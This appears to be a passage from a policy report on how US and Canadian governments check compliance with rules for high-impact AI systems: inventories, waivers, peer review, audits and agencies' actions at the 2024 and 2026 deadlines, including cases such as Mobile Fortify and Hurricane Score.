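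Accepting the risk immediately is quicker but probably unlawful. M-25-21 requires tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes. The model scores self-employed people but was tested without any, so the tests do not meet that requirement, and the official cannot make up for this by signing. If the reviewer had found the tests complete but the results disappointing, the official could have signed despite the objection.

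Testing would hardly make anyone less safe, so the waiver depends on the second ground, which requires the agency to show that the testing requirement would seriously obstruct critical work. It will struggle to show this if its investigators can choose files by other means for two months. They could use simple rules that experienced staff write by hand, which M-25-21 does not cover because they are not AI. The agency should still check the rules for obvious unfairness, since they could treat self-employed people as badly as the model does.

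Restricting the model to employees' claims looks best on these figures. If the reviewer's sample is typical, the model wrongly delays payments to 225 honest self-employed people each month, or 450 over the two months. Turning the model off for that group would avoid those delays but lose the flags on about 150 fraudulent claims. Investigators could find some of these in other ways, and the agency may be able to recover some of the money later. The agency would keep the benefit of the model for the other 700 claims a month, provided that its tests on employees gave good results.

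A partial suspension works only if the software can reliably exclude self-employed claimants. If many people have both a job and a business, or the records are out of date, the agency should suspend the whole model and stop using its scores to hold payments. It should also release payments already held because of a score, unless an investigator has found another reason to hold them.

Whichever it chooses, the agency should write down why it stopped, which claims are affected and what test results would allow it to restart. M-25-21 does not prescribe such a record. Without it, a new manager under pressure to catch more fraud could switch the model back on without knowing what was wrong with it.

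## Checking that agencies comply

An agency that uses a model to detect fraud may record that it has trained its officers, tested the model and stopped using it to score self-employed people. A reviewer can check whether the records are complete, whether the override or off switch works, and whether the agency really stopped using a system that broke the rules. Most official checks in the United States and Canada cover only the records.

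### From the project team to the public

In an American agency, the team that runs the system keeps the best evidence: the test results, training records, software logs and claimants' files. The independent reviewer sees the impact assessment and whatever else the team hands over. A careful reviewer might pull 200 flagged claims, as in the fraud-model example, but M-25-21 does not require reviewers to open any files.

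The Chief AI Officer keeps the agency's record of waivers and receives notice of its determinations, so the officer can see which uses the agency has excused or reclassified. These records do not reveal uses for which staff skipped a practice without telling anyone, and those are the most important to find.

Agencies also publish compliance plans explaining how they intend to follow the memo. A plan may describe a procedure for stopping AI that breaks the rules, but that is not evidence that anyone has used the procedure.

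The AI use case inventory, which most agencies must publish each year, contains more about individual systems. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency gives basic facts about each use it reports individually, such as the problem the AI is meant to solve, the vendor's name and the date the use began. For a fully deployed high-impact use, it also fills in nine fields on risk management.

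| Subject of the field | Form of the answer | What a reader still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Multiple choice | The results, and which groups the tests included |
| AI impact assessment | Multiple choice | What it concluded, and who accepted the risk |
| Potential impacts, and how the agency identified them | Free text | Whether any of them has occurred |
| Independent review | Multiple choice | Whether the reviewer objected |
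| Ongoing monitoring | Multiple choice | What the monitoring has found |
| Training for operators | Multiple choice | How many operators have completed it |
| Fail-safe | Multiple choice | Whether anyone has tried it |
| Appeal process | Multiple choice | How many people have appealed, and how many won |
| Feedback from users and the public | Choices from a list | What people complained about, and what the agency changed |

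None of these fields covers an officer's power to override the system, the plan to discontinue it, or the fallback. The fail-safe field comes closest, but agencies with very different arrangements could give the same answer. One agency might have switched its model off for a day last month and confirmed that payments continued, while another might have a page of instructions with the phone number of a manager who has since retired. Both could report that they have an appropriate fail-safe.

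Agencies also have a reason to avoid answering "no". Since 3 April 2026, an agency that reports a missing practice without a waiver has in effect admitted that it should have stopped using the AI. The official who fills in the form may work for the programme that would lose its system. Most officials probably answer honestly, but the answers are least reliable in the most important cases, where a truthful "no" would mean that the agency should have stopped using the system.

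### What the inventory leaves out

An agency completes the nine risk fields only if it has itself classed the use as high-impact. If it determines that a fraud score is not high-impact, the fields no longer apply, and readers have only the general description and the published reasons for that decision. Agencies also do not have to complete the fields for pilots or systems still in development.

OMB also lists 20 common uses of AI that agencies may report collectively, including drafting documents, sorting incoming email, transcribing meetings or interviews and summarising long reports. This makes sense for most office software, because thousands of near-identical entries would make the inventory harder to use. But an officer might use the same summarising tool on the medical evidence in a disability claim. If the summary becomes a principal basis for the decision, the agency must report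 that use individually. Someone has to notice the change first, and the collective entry would not show it.

The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit or publish an inventory. The Department of Defense must still report any waivers it grants and publish summaries of them, so the public may learn that it has excused a system from a required practice without having a list of the systems that comply.

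Other agencies can withhold information about a use if law or government policy justifies it, such as an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. They should remove only the details they cannot release. OMB forbids withholding information to hide inefficiency, breaches of the law or administrative error, or to avoid embarrassment. If an agency withholds uses that have waivers, it must still publish the number of such uses and how many requirements it has waived for each. This is one of the better safeguards because readers can at least see how much has been withheld.

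The inventory is weakest as evidence that an agency has stopped using a system. An agency must list a discontinued use as "retired" in the following year's inventory, and can then leave it out. The inventory has no field for the date or the reason, so a model that an agency switched off because it wrongly held people's payments would look the same as one whose contract had expired.

The inventories may not show that an agency temporarily stopped using a system. Agencies had to publish their 2025 inventories by 28 January 2026, about nine weeks before the deadline for the minimum practices. If an agency suspended a model in April and restored it in June, the model would be in use when each annual inventory was published. OMB told agencies to update their inventories "as appropriate" to reflect the April deadline, so a conscientious agency would have recorded the suspension. But an update replaces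 the old entry, so a reader would need saved copies of both versions to see the change.

Outsiders can also have trouble following one system from year to year. Each use has a unique identifier that the agency must never reuse, but OMB allows agencies to delete the identifiers from the public file. Readers then have to match systems by name and description, which agencies can change. Publishing the identifiers would take almost no effort and make reclassified or missing systems much easier to find.

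### Who can look behind the answers

OMB has committed to working with agencies to check their submissions against the required fields. This check can catch a blank answer or an obvious contradiction, such as a high-impact use with no impact assessment, but it is unlikely to catch an agency that answers "yes" when the true answer is "no".

M-25-21 also mentions "periodic accountability reviews", in which agencies must be ready to report how they have carried out the minimum practices. These reviews could be much more thorough, since OMB could ask for test results or the record of a shutdown. But the memo does not specify how often reviews take place, what evidence OMB should examine or whether OMB should publish the results. If OMB found an agency using a non-compliant model and told the agency to stop, the people whose claims the model had scored might never hear about it.

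Two kinds of auditor can check compliance without relying on OMB's form. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Inspectors general work inside agencies, but the law protects their independence and gives them a right to see the agency's records. Either could interview officers, compare the inventory with the software logs and ask to watch a shutdown. They cannot order an agency to switch a system off, and they have many other programmes to examine. Their main power is to publish what they find, which can embarrass an agency in front of the committees that approve its budget.

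### Canada's checks before launch

A Canadian department has to publish more about each system it assesses than an American agency, which publishes a row in a spreadsheet. The Canadian department's Algorithmic Impact Assessment includes answers about the decision, the data and the safeguards, but the department answers the questions itself. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to be ready to supply documentary evidence on request, so others may not see that evidence unless they ask for it.

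Peer review is the main independent check. For systems at level II and above, the Government of Canada asks reviewers to confirm the impact level, look for gaps in compliance and examine issues such as data quality, fairness and security. If the reviewer finds the assessment needs updating, the review should pause until the department has dealt with the problem. A level IV system needs at least two independent reports. The department's assistant deputy minister receives the findings and the project team's response before deciding whether to launch the system.

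The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. The Government of Canada recognises payment as a possible conflict of interest and warns against departments reviewing each other's systems. It recommends that reviewers come from outside the department and not from a closely related line of business. These precautions help, but a reviewer who hopes for more work may still play down a serious problem.

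A more basic limit of peer review is that reviewers mostly examine documents. The suggested file includes the points where humans can intervene, the audit trails and, at levels III and IV, the continuity and contingency plans. Reviewers also look at evidence from tests that the system is ready for real conditions. But the guide does not list a live test of an override or a shutdown among the areas to assess, and reviewers need not reproduce the system's outputs. A reviewer could approve a well-written contingency plan for an office whose staff had never decided a claim by hand. The review also takes place before launch, so reviewers cannot observe whether officers accept wrong outputs in daily work.

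### The signed summary and the annual report

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* records complaints from people outside the government about the lack of public information on whether departments were complying. The official response was to check compliance with the transparency rules through the Management Accountability Framework, the Secretariat's regular assessment of how well departments are run. That could help the Secretariat, but applicants would not necessarily learn whether a particular system complied.

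The Secretariat proposed further checks in 2024. An assistant deputy minister would have to approve the impact assessment before it was published. The same official would also approve a summary of how the system was "fair, effective, transparent" and met the directive's requirements, and send it to the Secretariat before the system launched. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat slides, the Chief Information Officer of Canada would monitor how departments carried out the policy and publish an annual summary of their reports.

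The 2025 text includes the first of these changes: Mabkhout confirms that it requires departments to approve the final assessment. The text probably includes the signed summary too, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's October 2025 guide cites two reporting clauses, and the summary was planned as the second.

It is less clear whether the Secretariat adopted the proposal for an annual public summary. Its Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance, which fits the proposal on monitoring, but that does not show that it must publish anything. No annual summary seems to have appeared. This is weak evidence that the Secretariat dropped the idea, because older systems had until June 2026 to meet the amended directive and the first summary might come after that.

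A signature has some value because an assistant deputy minister who has signed a statement that the system complies cannot easily blame the software team later, and may ask harder questions before signing. But the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed collecting the signed summary before the system went into production. A department could sign in good faith in January and lose its last trained caseworker in August. A yearly signature, accompanied by the date of the last shutdown rehearsal, would be more useful.

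### What Canada's AI Register shows

Outsiders can also use the federal AI Register to look for gaps. The government first released the register, which covers 409 systems, in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed every entry to see how the register presents responsibility, uncertainty and human judgment.

They first counted features such as each system's status, developer and intended users. They then coded the descriptions with a framework called ADMAPS, which divides government use of algorithms into the algorithm, the bureaucratic process around it and the discretion of the people who use it. One author did the initial coding, and all four refined it together. They treated consistently missing information as a finding, so an entry that described a risk score without mentioning how officers should interpret it counted as evidence.

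About 86% of the systems are for government employees, so their judgment should be central to how the systems work. Yet Das and colleagues found that entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret outputs, recognise failures or combine the results with their own expertise. Many entries emphasise speed and reduced workload, and many mention no risk of error.

Their clearest example is Fuzzy Search/SSAName3, a tool the Canada Border Services Agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers review the flags, so a reader cannot tell whether officers have a real power to override a flag or must always act on it.

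The study has limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They examined the register and not the daily use of the systems, so border officers may have a detailed manual and good training that the register does not mention. The coding also depends on interpretation, and the team did not measure how consistently different coders would classify the same entry.

The result was also somewhat predictable from the register's design. Its fields cover matters such as capabilities, data sources, vendors and results, but not overrides, training or fallbacks. Departments mostly reported only what the fields covered, though a few volunteered more. The entry for a security screening tool, for example, says that humans make the final decisions. The study is therefore better evidence about the register than about the departments. Whoever is to blame, the missing information makes it hard to check compliance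 using the register. Adding two fields, one for who can override the system and one for when staff last worked without it, would help considerably.

Some systems may be missing from the AI register. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a widely criticized tool that the immigration department uses in processing visa and permit applications. The department may have listed it under another name or left it out. Officials may also not regard it as AI. That would explain its absence from the register but would not exempt it from the directive, which also covers simpler software.

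### Counting the missing assessments

The register also allows a rough estimate of how many impact assessments are missing. The table compares the 32 published assessments that Mabkhout counted with different groups of registered systems, using percentages from Das and colleagues.

| Group of registered systems | Approximate number | 32 assessments as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All systems | 409 | 8% |
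| Systems in production | 160 | 20% |
| Systems that use personal information | 88 | 36% |

The first comparison is the least fair, because 44% of the systems are still in development. The last group, systems that use personal information, is probably closer to the systems that affect decisions about people, but it includes some that are not in production. If systems in this group are as likely as the others to be in production, about 34 of them are, which is almost the same as the number of assessments.

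The totals do not show whether departments have assessed nearly everything they should, and the shortfall could be small or very large. The 32 assessments may include software that is not AI and so is not in the register. Almost a quarter of the register's entries do not specify what data the system uses, so more systems may use personal information than the register shows. The register also contains systems from the Canada Revenue Agency, which the directive does not bind.

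Other evidence suggests a real shortfall. Das and colleagues noticed few completed assessments when they went through the entries. They also cite the TAG Register, an independent list of automated tools in Canadian government, which records public government assessments for only 4% of 303 tools. Some of those tools may also be outside the directive. To settle the matter, someone would have to check whether each system in production helps an official make a decision about a person and, if so, look for its assessment. The Secretariat could do this quickly because it can ask departments about unclear cases.

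### Which checks reach the off switch

The table shows what each check can establish. "Possible" means that the people doing the check could find out but do not have to.

| Check | Is the paperwork complete? | Does the override or off switch work? | Did the agency stop a non-compliant system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inventory | Partly, from the agency's own answers | No | Only that a use has ended, without a reason |
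| US independent reviewer | Yes | Possible | Not normally |
| US Chief AI Officer | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| OMB accountability review | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| Audit by the GAO or an inspector general | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| Canadian impact assessment | Partly, from the department's own answers | No | No |
| Canadian peer review | Yes, before launch | Possible | No |
| Canadian signed summary, as proposed in 2024 | Partly, on the department's word | No | No |
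| Canadian AI Register | No | No | Only the system's listed status |

Neither country routinely requires someone from outside the programme to watch officers reject a wrong output, or to confirm that a switched-off model has stopped affecting decisions. Some officials could make these checks, but they are not required to.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text requires a department that buys proprietary software to keep the government's right to access and test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and its right to have outside experts do the testing. Mabkhout cites the same rights in the 2025 text. Without them, a vendor could refuse to let an auditor run test cases or inspect an old version of the software. An American agency would be wise to put similar terms in its contracts.

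### What an auditor should request

An auditor who wants to know whether the controls work should ask for evidence that people produce by using them. For a benefits system, a short list would include:

- the override log, together with a random sample of outputs that officers accepted;
- the results of the latest test with seeded errors or blind re-decision, with an explanation of how the office chose the cases;
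- records of the last rehearsal without the system, including its date, its length, how many claims staff decided each day and whether anyone fixed the problems it exposed;
- a dated deactivation record for each stop, with the name of the person who ordered it, the software version, the claims affected and the conditions for restarting;
- the software's activity logs and the vendor's invoices for the weeks after the stop;
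- a sample of files that officers decided after the stop, to see whether old scores were still in them;
- the dates of all determinations and waivers, so that the auditor can see whether a system changed category shortly before a deadline.

Auditors need the activity logs because a deactivation record is only a statement by the agency. Suppose the agency with the fraud model recorded on 3 April that it had stopped using the model for self-employed claimants, who accounted for 300 of its 1,000 monthly flags. If the log for May still shows about 1,000 flags, the model is probably still flagging these claimants. If it shows about 700, the auditor should still open some of their files, because a flag from before 3 April could still be holding up a payment.

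The auditor should also test the controls directly. The auditor could ask an officer to reject an output in a fictional case, and note how many approvals this takes and whether the payment changes. The auditor could then ask the person named in the shutdown plan, without notice, to explain how to turn the model off. If that person has to call colleagues to find out who has the password, the plan does not work, even if the paperwork is complete.

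### Self-certification or outside audit

Agencies have good reasons to certify most of their own work. The Government of Canada suggests allowing one to three months for a peer review, and an agency that had to wait that long for every minor update might leave a known fault in place. Programme staff also understand the work. An experienced caseworker would see immediately that a self-employed person's two payments in January came from the same invoice, while an outside expert in machine learning might not.

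Secrecy is also a legitimate concern, because if an agency published the exact rules of its fraud model, some people would arrange their claims to score just below the threshold. But an audit does not have to be public in every detail. Canadian peer reviewers need security clearance, and departments can publish a plain-language summary if they justify withholding the full review. The need for secrecy is a good reason to choose auditors carefully and edit what they publish, but a poor reason to have no outside auditor.

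The objection that checks cause delays applies mainly to checks before launch. An auditor who visits after a system has been running for six months does not delay its launch, and can examine real overrides instead of plans for them. Auditors' lack of expertise is a more serious difficulty, but they can borrow a caseworker from another office to help read the files.

An agency that certifies its own compliance has a conflict of interest, even if its staff have the right expertise. The people who know most about a fraud-detection model, for example, may also have promised savings from it, and an honest report could force them to switch it off. They can reasonably certify facts that others can easily check later, such as whether an impact assessment exists, but they should not be the only people to judge whether officers catch the model's errors or whether it was actually switched off.

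Auditing every system each year would be too expensive, so outside auditors would have to choose which to audit. If an agency has 40 high-impact uses and auditors pick four at random each year, any one system has a 41% chance of being audited within five years. They could improve on this by always including systems with a waiver, a recent determination or a recorded shutdown, and picking the rest at random so that any system could still be audited.

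## What US agencies did at the 2024 and 2026 deadlines

US agencies had to fix their riskier uses of AI or stop them by 1 December 2024 under M-24-10, and again by 3 April 2026 under M-25-21. In 2024 OMB gave most of these uses more time. In 2026 agencies mostly reported compliance, moved systems into categories that the requirements do not cover, or published nothing. They retired some systems, but no agency seems to have named one that it stopped because a required practice was missing.

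### December 2024

OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) covered 1,757 uses of AI at 37 agencies. The agencies classed 227 of them as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides healthcare and benefits to veterans, had 145 of these, according to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024).

OMB granted extensions for 206 of the 227 uses (91%), according to the Chief Information Officers Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). Agencies most often wanted more time to carry out independent evaluations and impact assessments and to reduce emerging risks. OMB considered whether refusing an extension would interrupt critical services, which favoured the agencies that depended most on their AI systems, as the waiver rules do.

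The council's *AI in Action* says that OMB granted extensions "in select cases", but 206 of the 227 riskier uses received one. *AI in Action* also reports that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the riskier uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Many agencies were probably close to complying, because a use needed an extension if it lacked even one required practice.

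The figure of 206 may be slightly too high. It leaves only 21 of the 227 riskier uses across the government without an extension, but the Department of Homeland Security alone reported 24 that complied without one. The inventory also grew after December. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the riskier share of the 2024 inventory at roughly 16%. If that is a share of the later total of 2,133 uses, given in the privacy group EPIC's *Government Use of AI*, about 340 uses were riskier, and the extension figures cover only the first 227.

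Homeland Security gave the fullest public account. In *AI at DHS*, Hysen (2024), the department's Chief AI Officer, wrote that it had 29 riskier AI uses in operation. He had issued no waivers, and OMB had extended the deadline for the five uses that did not yet comply. The department still needed information from vendors on subjects such as training data and accuracy. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* criticises the department's inventory for not explaining why those five systems were too important to switch off in the meantime.

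One of the 24 compliant uses stayed in operation after the deadline prompted more testing for bias. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used this model, called Hurricane Score, to predict whether people it was monitoring outside detention would abscond. Hysen ruled that the model was rights-impacting, so it had to comply by the deadline or shut down. The review found that ICE had not tested it enough for bias. Hysen's team and ICE then compared its scores with what people had done, found no meaningful difference in accuracy by age, gender or nation of origin, and kept the model.

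The extra test was an improvement, but it addressed only one of the model's risks. According to Mackler's *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (2026), the score took account of how closely ICE was already monitoring someone. Stricter monitoring could therefore raise a person's score, which could then justify even stricter monitoring. A comparison between demographic groups could easily miss this feedback, since it could affect every group equally.

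Hysen also found that 27 uses did not meet the definition of riskier AI, although OMB presumed that they did. One was the AI that border surveillance towers use to distinguish people from similarly shaped objects. He excluded it on the grounds that agents reviewed every alert before acting, but still told Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to follow the minimum practices. Just Security objects that the whole purpose of an alert is to start a process that can end in someone's detention.

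None of these accounts identifies a system that an agency stopped using in December 2024 because it was non-compliant. CBP, part of Homeland Security, planned to drop Fivecast ONYX, a tool for searching social media, in 2025 for budget reasons. CBP One, an app for people seeking asylum at the border, closed on 20 January 2025, the day the new president took office. The app had not needed an extension, so on paper it was compliant when it closed.

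### The April 2026 survey

By April 2026 the federal inventory had grown to about 3,600 uses, including 445 that agencies had classed as high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally of OMB's file, attributes 215 of these to VA, 114 to the Department of Justice and 55 to Homeland Security. These three departments account for 86% of the high-impact uses, so what they did matters far more than how many agencies complied.

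For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline. The VA gave the most substantial answer. It had filled in the nine risk fields for 90 high-impact uses in operation, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment, where the requirements do not apply.

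GAO's *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges* (2025) reports that VA had earlier named difficulty in complying with federal policy as one of its challenges. Completing the fields for 90 uses was therefore a substantial task, though the entries are self-reported. Any system that VA moved back to pre-deployment should also be out of use, but the changed label doesn't confirm that it is.

The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet federal standards. This is the closest any agency came to reporting that it had followed the duty to stop. But Labor's new inventory lists only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents, and its previous inventory had no risk levels. The inventories therefore don't show which systems Labor stopped, or whether it stopped any.

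NASA also said it had complied and had removed noncompliant uses. But its inventory lists one high-impact use, for which monitoring arrangements are still in progress and no independent review has been completed. Either the inventory was out of date or NASA was wrong about its compliance.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was more candid, telling FedScoop that it was still checking its uses. Its inventory listed one deployed high-impact use, which had not yet met all the requirements. The agency had also reclassified a records management system as not high-impact. It revised its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) again on 4 May, so it may have finished the work a month late.

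The Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. This may well have been right, since staff can use a general office assistant without basing important decisions on it. But the change came in the month of the deadline and removed the need to comply.

A State Department spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing, but its inventory listed one high-impact use as retired that had been a pilot earlier in the year. The inventory gave no information about an appeal process for the department's other two high-impact uses. The General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's property and purchasing, had terminated no uses for non-compliance. Its inventory gives no risk levels, so outsiders cannot check whether it should have terminated any. Three other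 agencies, including the National Science Foundation, reported no high-impact uses.

FedScoop found only one active waiver that it could describe, at Energy's Los Alamos laboratory. The Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The tool did not need a waiver, because Energy classed it as not high-impact. A month before the deadline, Langevin (2026) had found in *Who Governs Government AI* that Labor expected to issue no waivers, and that Homeland Security and the General Services Administration had not disclosed whether they had any.

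The departments of Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice and Transportation had neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update. Justice and Homeland Security together had 38% of the government's high-impact uses. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's operations for more than 50 days. The shutdown could explain a late update, but it is a weaker excuse for keeping an unfinished system in use. The rule requires agencies to stop using a system if they lack the staff to complete its safeguards.

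### Mobile Fortify and the late inventory

The most prominent test of the rule was Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to photograph people and compare the images with government records. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security's January inventory classed the app as high-impact and listed it as in use by ICE and CBP since May 2025. ICE had not completed an impact assessment or its monitoring arrangements, and it had not established a fail-safe or a way for people to appeal.

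CBP, by contrast, reported sufficient monitoring for the same app, according to Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Tech Used To Hunt Migrants Was Deployed Without Required Privacy*. Techdirt also notes that OMB issued its guidance before the app went into use. ICE therefore could not argue that the app predated the rules, and it should probably have finished the assessment before giving agents the app. A coalition letter published by EPIC (2025) adds that ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specifically for Mobile Fortify, which is a separate requirement.

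If the January answers were still accurate on 3 April, ICE had to stop using Mobile Fortify or get a waiver. FedScoop described the app that month as still in use, and the department had published nothing showing that ICE had completed the missing practices. ICE may have completed them in time without telling the public, but on the published record, Mobile Fortify is the most serious case of a system that appears to have stayed in use without the required safeguards.

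Homeland Security finally posted an updated AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the risk fields for its high-impact uses. It does not discuss Mobile Fortify, so it does not show whether ICE had created an appeal process or a fail-safe by then.

The department had also changed several other entries. ICE moved a licence plate tool back to the pilot stage, although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted all its risk information, which had only said "in-progress". The pilot label could exempt the tool from the full requirements. Unless ICE had really reduced the tool to a small trial, the change was a way to keep using it without finishing the risk work.

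CBP removed the high-impact classification from an app that lets travellers confirm their identity, and erased the risk information it had already published, without giving a reason. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides applications for immigration benefits, also removed the classification from its use of a visa database, saying the tool was an advanced search function and not a principal basis for decisions. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, instead raised a screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact.

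The department had marked four uses as "retired" since January. ICE had ended Hurricane Score and a tool that scored job applicants' résumés. The Coast Guard had ended a system for spotting people in distress in the water, and CBP had dropped a coding tool that was not high-impact. The department also deleted its entry for AskTSA, an assistant for staff who answer travellers' questions, without saying whether TSA had stopped using it.

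### The outcomes sorted

The table sorts the reported cases by outcome. The last column gives the most likely connection with the OMB rules.

| Outcome | Cases | Connection with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Extended | 206 uses in December 2024, including five at Homeland Security | Direct |
| Retired or closed | Fivecast ONYX (planned for 2025) | None apparent; CBP cited its budget |
| Retired or closed | CBP One | None apparent; it closed on the day the president took office |
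| Retired or closed | 72 VA uses of all kinds, by January 2026 | Mostly unknown |
| Retired or closed | ICE's résumé tool | Plausible |
| Retired or closed | Hurricane Score | Possible, but it had passed the 2024 review |
| Retired or closed | The Coast Guard's rescue system; State's pilot | Unknown |
| Retired or closed | CBP's coding tool | None, because it was not high-impact |
| Paused or discontinued | Unnamed uses at Labor | Direct, on the department's word |
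| Removed | Unnamed uses at NASA | Direct, on the agency's word |
| Retired or returned to pre-deployment | Four VA uses | Probable, because of the timing |
| Returned to testing | ICE's licence plate tool | Probable, because the pilot label can bring an exemption |
| Reclassified | EPA's records system; two Copilot uses at Energy; CBP's traveller app; the visa database | Probable for the April changes, less clear for those in July |
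| Waived | The Los Alamos search tool | Unnecessary, if Energy classed it correctly |
| Still in use with unfinished practices | EPA's remaining high-impact use; probably Mobile Fortify; possibly NASA's one high-impact use | The rules required a stop or a waiver |
| Deleted from the inventory | AskTSA | Unknown |

### Whether the rule ended these projects

Agencies often end software projects because money runs out, a contract expires or the software isn't very useful. About 9% of all uses in the 2025 inventory were already retired. An agency that retires a system near a deadline may therefore have done so for one of these reasons.

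Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) reports that VA had marked 72 uses as retired, almost a third of the number in its 2024 inventory. VA defines "retired" to include projects whose "development and/or use" had ended. One of them was a tool for finding patient safety problems in reports of computer faults. In 2024 VA had listed it only as "initiated", so staff may never have used it in their daily work, and it would be misleading to count it as a system that the government switched off.

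The rule should affect high-impact uses most, so one way to look for its effect is to compare how often agencies retired those uses and others. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted 174 high-impact tools in development or operation at VA, while AI Analytics counts 215 in total. If the other 41 are retired uses, VA had retired 19% of its high-impact uses and 20% of the rest. These similar rates are not evidence that the rule had pushed VA to retire its riskier systems in particular, at least before the deadline.

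Homeland Security, by contrast, retired four uses between January and July, and three of them were high-impact, compared with only 51 of its 205 active uses in January. A random choice of four would include at least three high-impact uses only about 5% of the time. But four retirements are very few, and high-impact systems also attract more criticism, which could lead an agency to drop them even without a rule.

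ICE's résumé tool is the most likely case of an agency stopping a tool because of the rule. ICE introduced it in January 2026 with the testing, impact assessment, independent review and monitoring all unfinished, and had retired it by July. But ICE may have had another reason to retire it. NBC News had reported that an error in an AI résumé tool sent some ICE recruits to offices without training. This may not have been the same tool, but if it was, ICE had a good reason to drop it regardless of what OMB required.

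The evidence that the rules led ICE to retire Hurricane Score is weaker. ICE had used it since 2019, and the department had declared it compliant in 2024 under a memo with stricter rules on discrimination. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, guessed in an interview with FedScoop that the tool had not helped ICE as intended. ICE might also have found a new fault when it repeated the review for the 2026 deadline, but the inventory lists no reason.

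In most of these cases, a deactivation record that named the missing practice would establish why the agency switched the system off. Without one, the order of events can help. If the software logs show that ICE scored its last résumé on 2 April, the deadline is the likely cause, but it is probably irrelevant if ICE stopped in January, just after discovering the error. The budget and the contract are also relevant for an older system such as Hurricane Score. If ICE had decided before the review began not to renew the contract, the review did not end the system.

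An agency can also end a project for more than one reason. A manager may decide that a mediocre tool is not worth two months of testing, even though the agency would have kept using it if no tests had been required. In that case the rule was useful, but the manager will probably record the reason as cost or poor results. Public records may therefore understate the effect of the rules as well as overstate it.

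### Why there were so few stops

A low number of stops would be good news if agencies had made their systems safe in time, and there is some evidence that they did. Agencies had completed most of their impact assessments by the end of 2024, and Hurricane Score stayed in use then because ICE carried out a missing test. VA's 90 completed entries also suggest that the 2026 deadline prompted work. Many agencies should have been ready, because they had known about similar requirements since March 2024.

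Nearly all of this evidence comes from the agencies themselves, and OMB's central file does not confirm it. AI Analytics, which rebuilt its tally from that file in August, found the safeguard fields blank for about 71% of the 445 high-impact uses and a completed impact assessment for only 37. These numbers understate compliance because the 445 include retired and unfinished systems, for which agencies do not have to complete the fields. The file also seems not to include VA's new entries, since Government Executive (2026) reports that OMB last updated it on 14 April.

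The small number of stops could also mean that agencies left risky systems out of the high-impact category. Across the government, agencies decided that 110 uses were not high-impact although OMB presumed they were, and 46 of these were at Homeland Security in January. One was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps ICE officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department said the tool produced only standardised addresses, which were not a principal basis for any decision.

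The high-impact share of the inventory, 12%, was also lower than the 16% that agencies had put in the two riskier categories the year before. About half of that drop came from NASA, which listed 425 uses, up from 18, mainly because it began to report research projects. Only one of NASA's uses was high-impact, and without NASA the share would have been about 14%. It is harder to explain why the Department of Health and Human Services, which has a public health mission, listed only two high-impact uses out of 447.

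The best evidence of lenient classification comes from VA, because inspectors there looked at how staff used the tools. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two general-purpose chatbots that VA had not classed as high-impact. In one app where staff shared prompts, 79 of the 135 prompts were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes. VA had classed Ambient AI Scribe, which also drafts clinical notes, as high-impact and tested it accordingly. VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a chatbot writes new text that can end up in a patient's record.

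The inspectors could not measure how widely staff used the chatbots in patient care, and the shared prompts may not be typical. They found no patient harm, but they could hardly have found any because VA does not label records written with AI. A search of VA's safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, found no mention of AI. VA agreed to consider stronger safeguards for the chatbots, with a target date of April 2027, a year after the deadline. Until then, clinicians can apparently keep using the chatbots without the practices that VA requires for Ambient AI Scribe.

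The inspectors themselves used one of the two chatbots to review documents and interviews for their report, and classed that use as not high-impact. The classification was reasonable because they checked the output against the sources and did not base decisions on it. An agency that classifies a chatbot only once, at purchase, will miss the difference between this use and a clinical one.

Weak enforcement would also keep the number of stops low. EPA's inventory showed a deployed high-impact use that had not met all the requirements after the deadline, and Homeland Security took until July to publish its answers. FedScoop reports no penalty for the delay. Mackler writes that the department's inspector general found it had not done enough to show that its AI complied with the rules. These cases are more direct evidence of weak enforcement than the low number of stops, because the agencies had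 accepted the high-impact label for these systems and still could not show that they had met the requirements.

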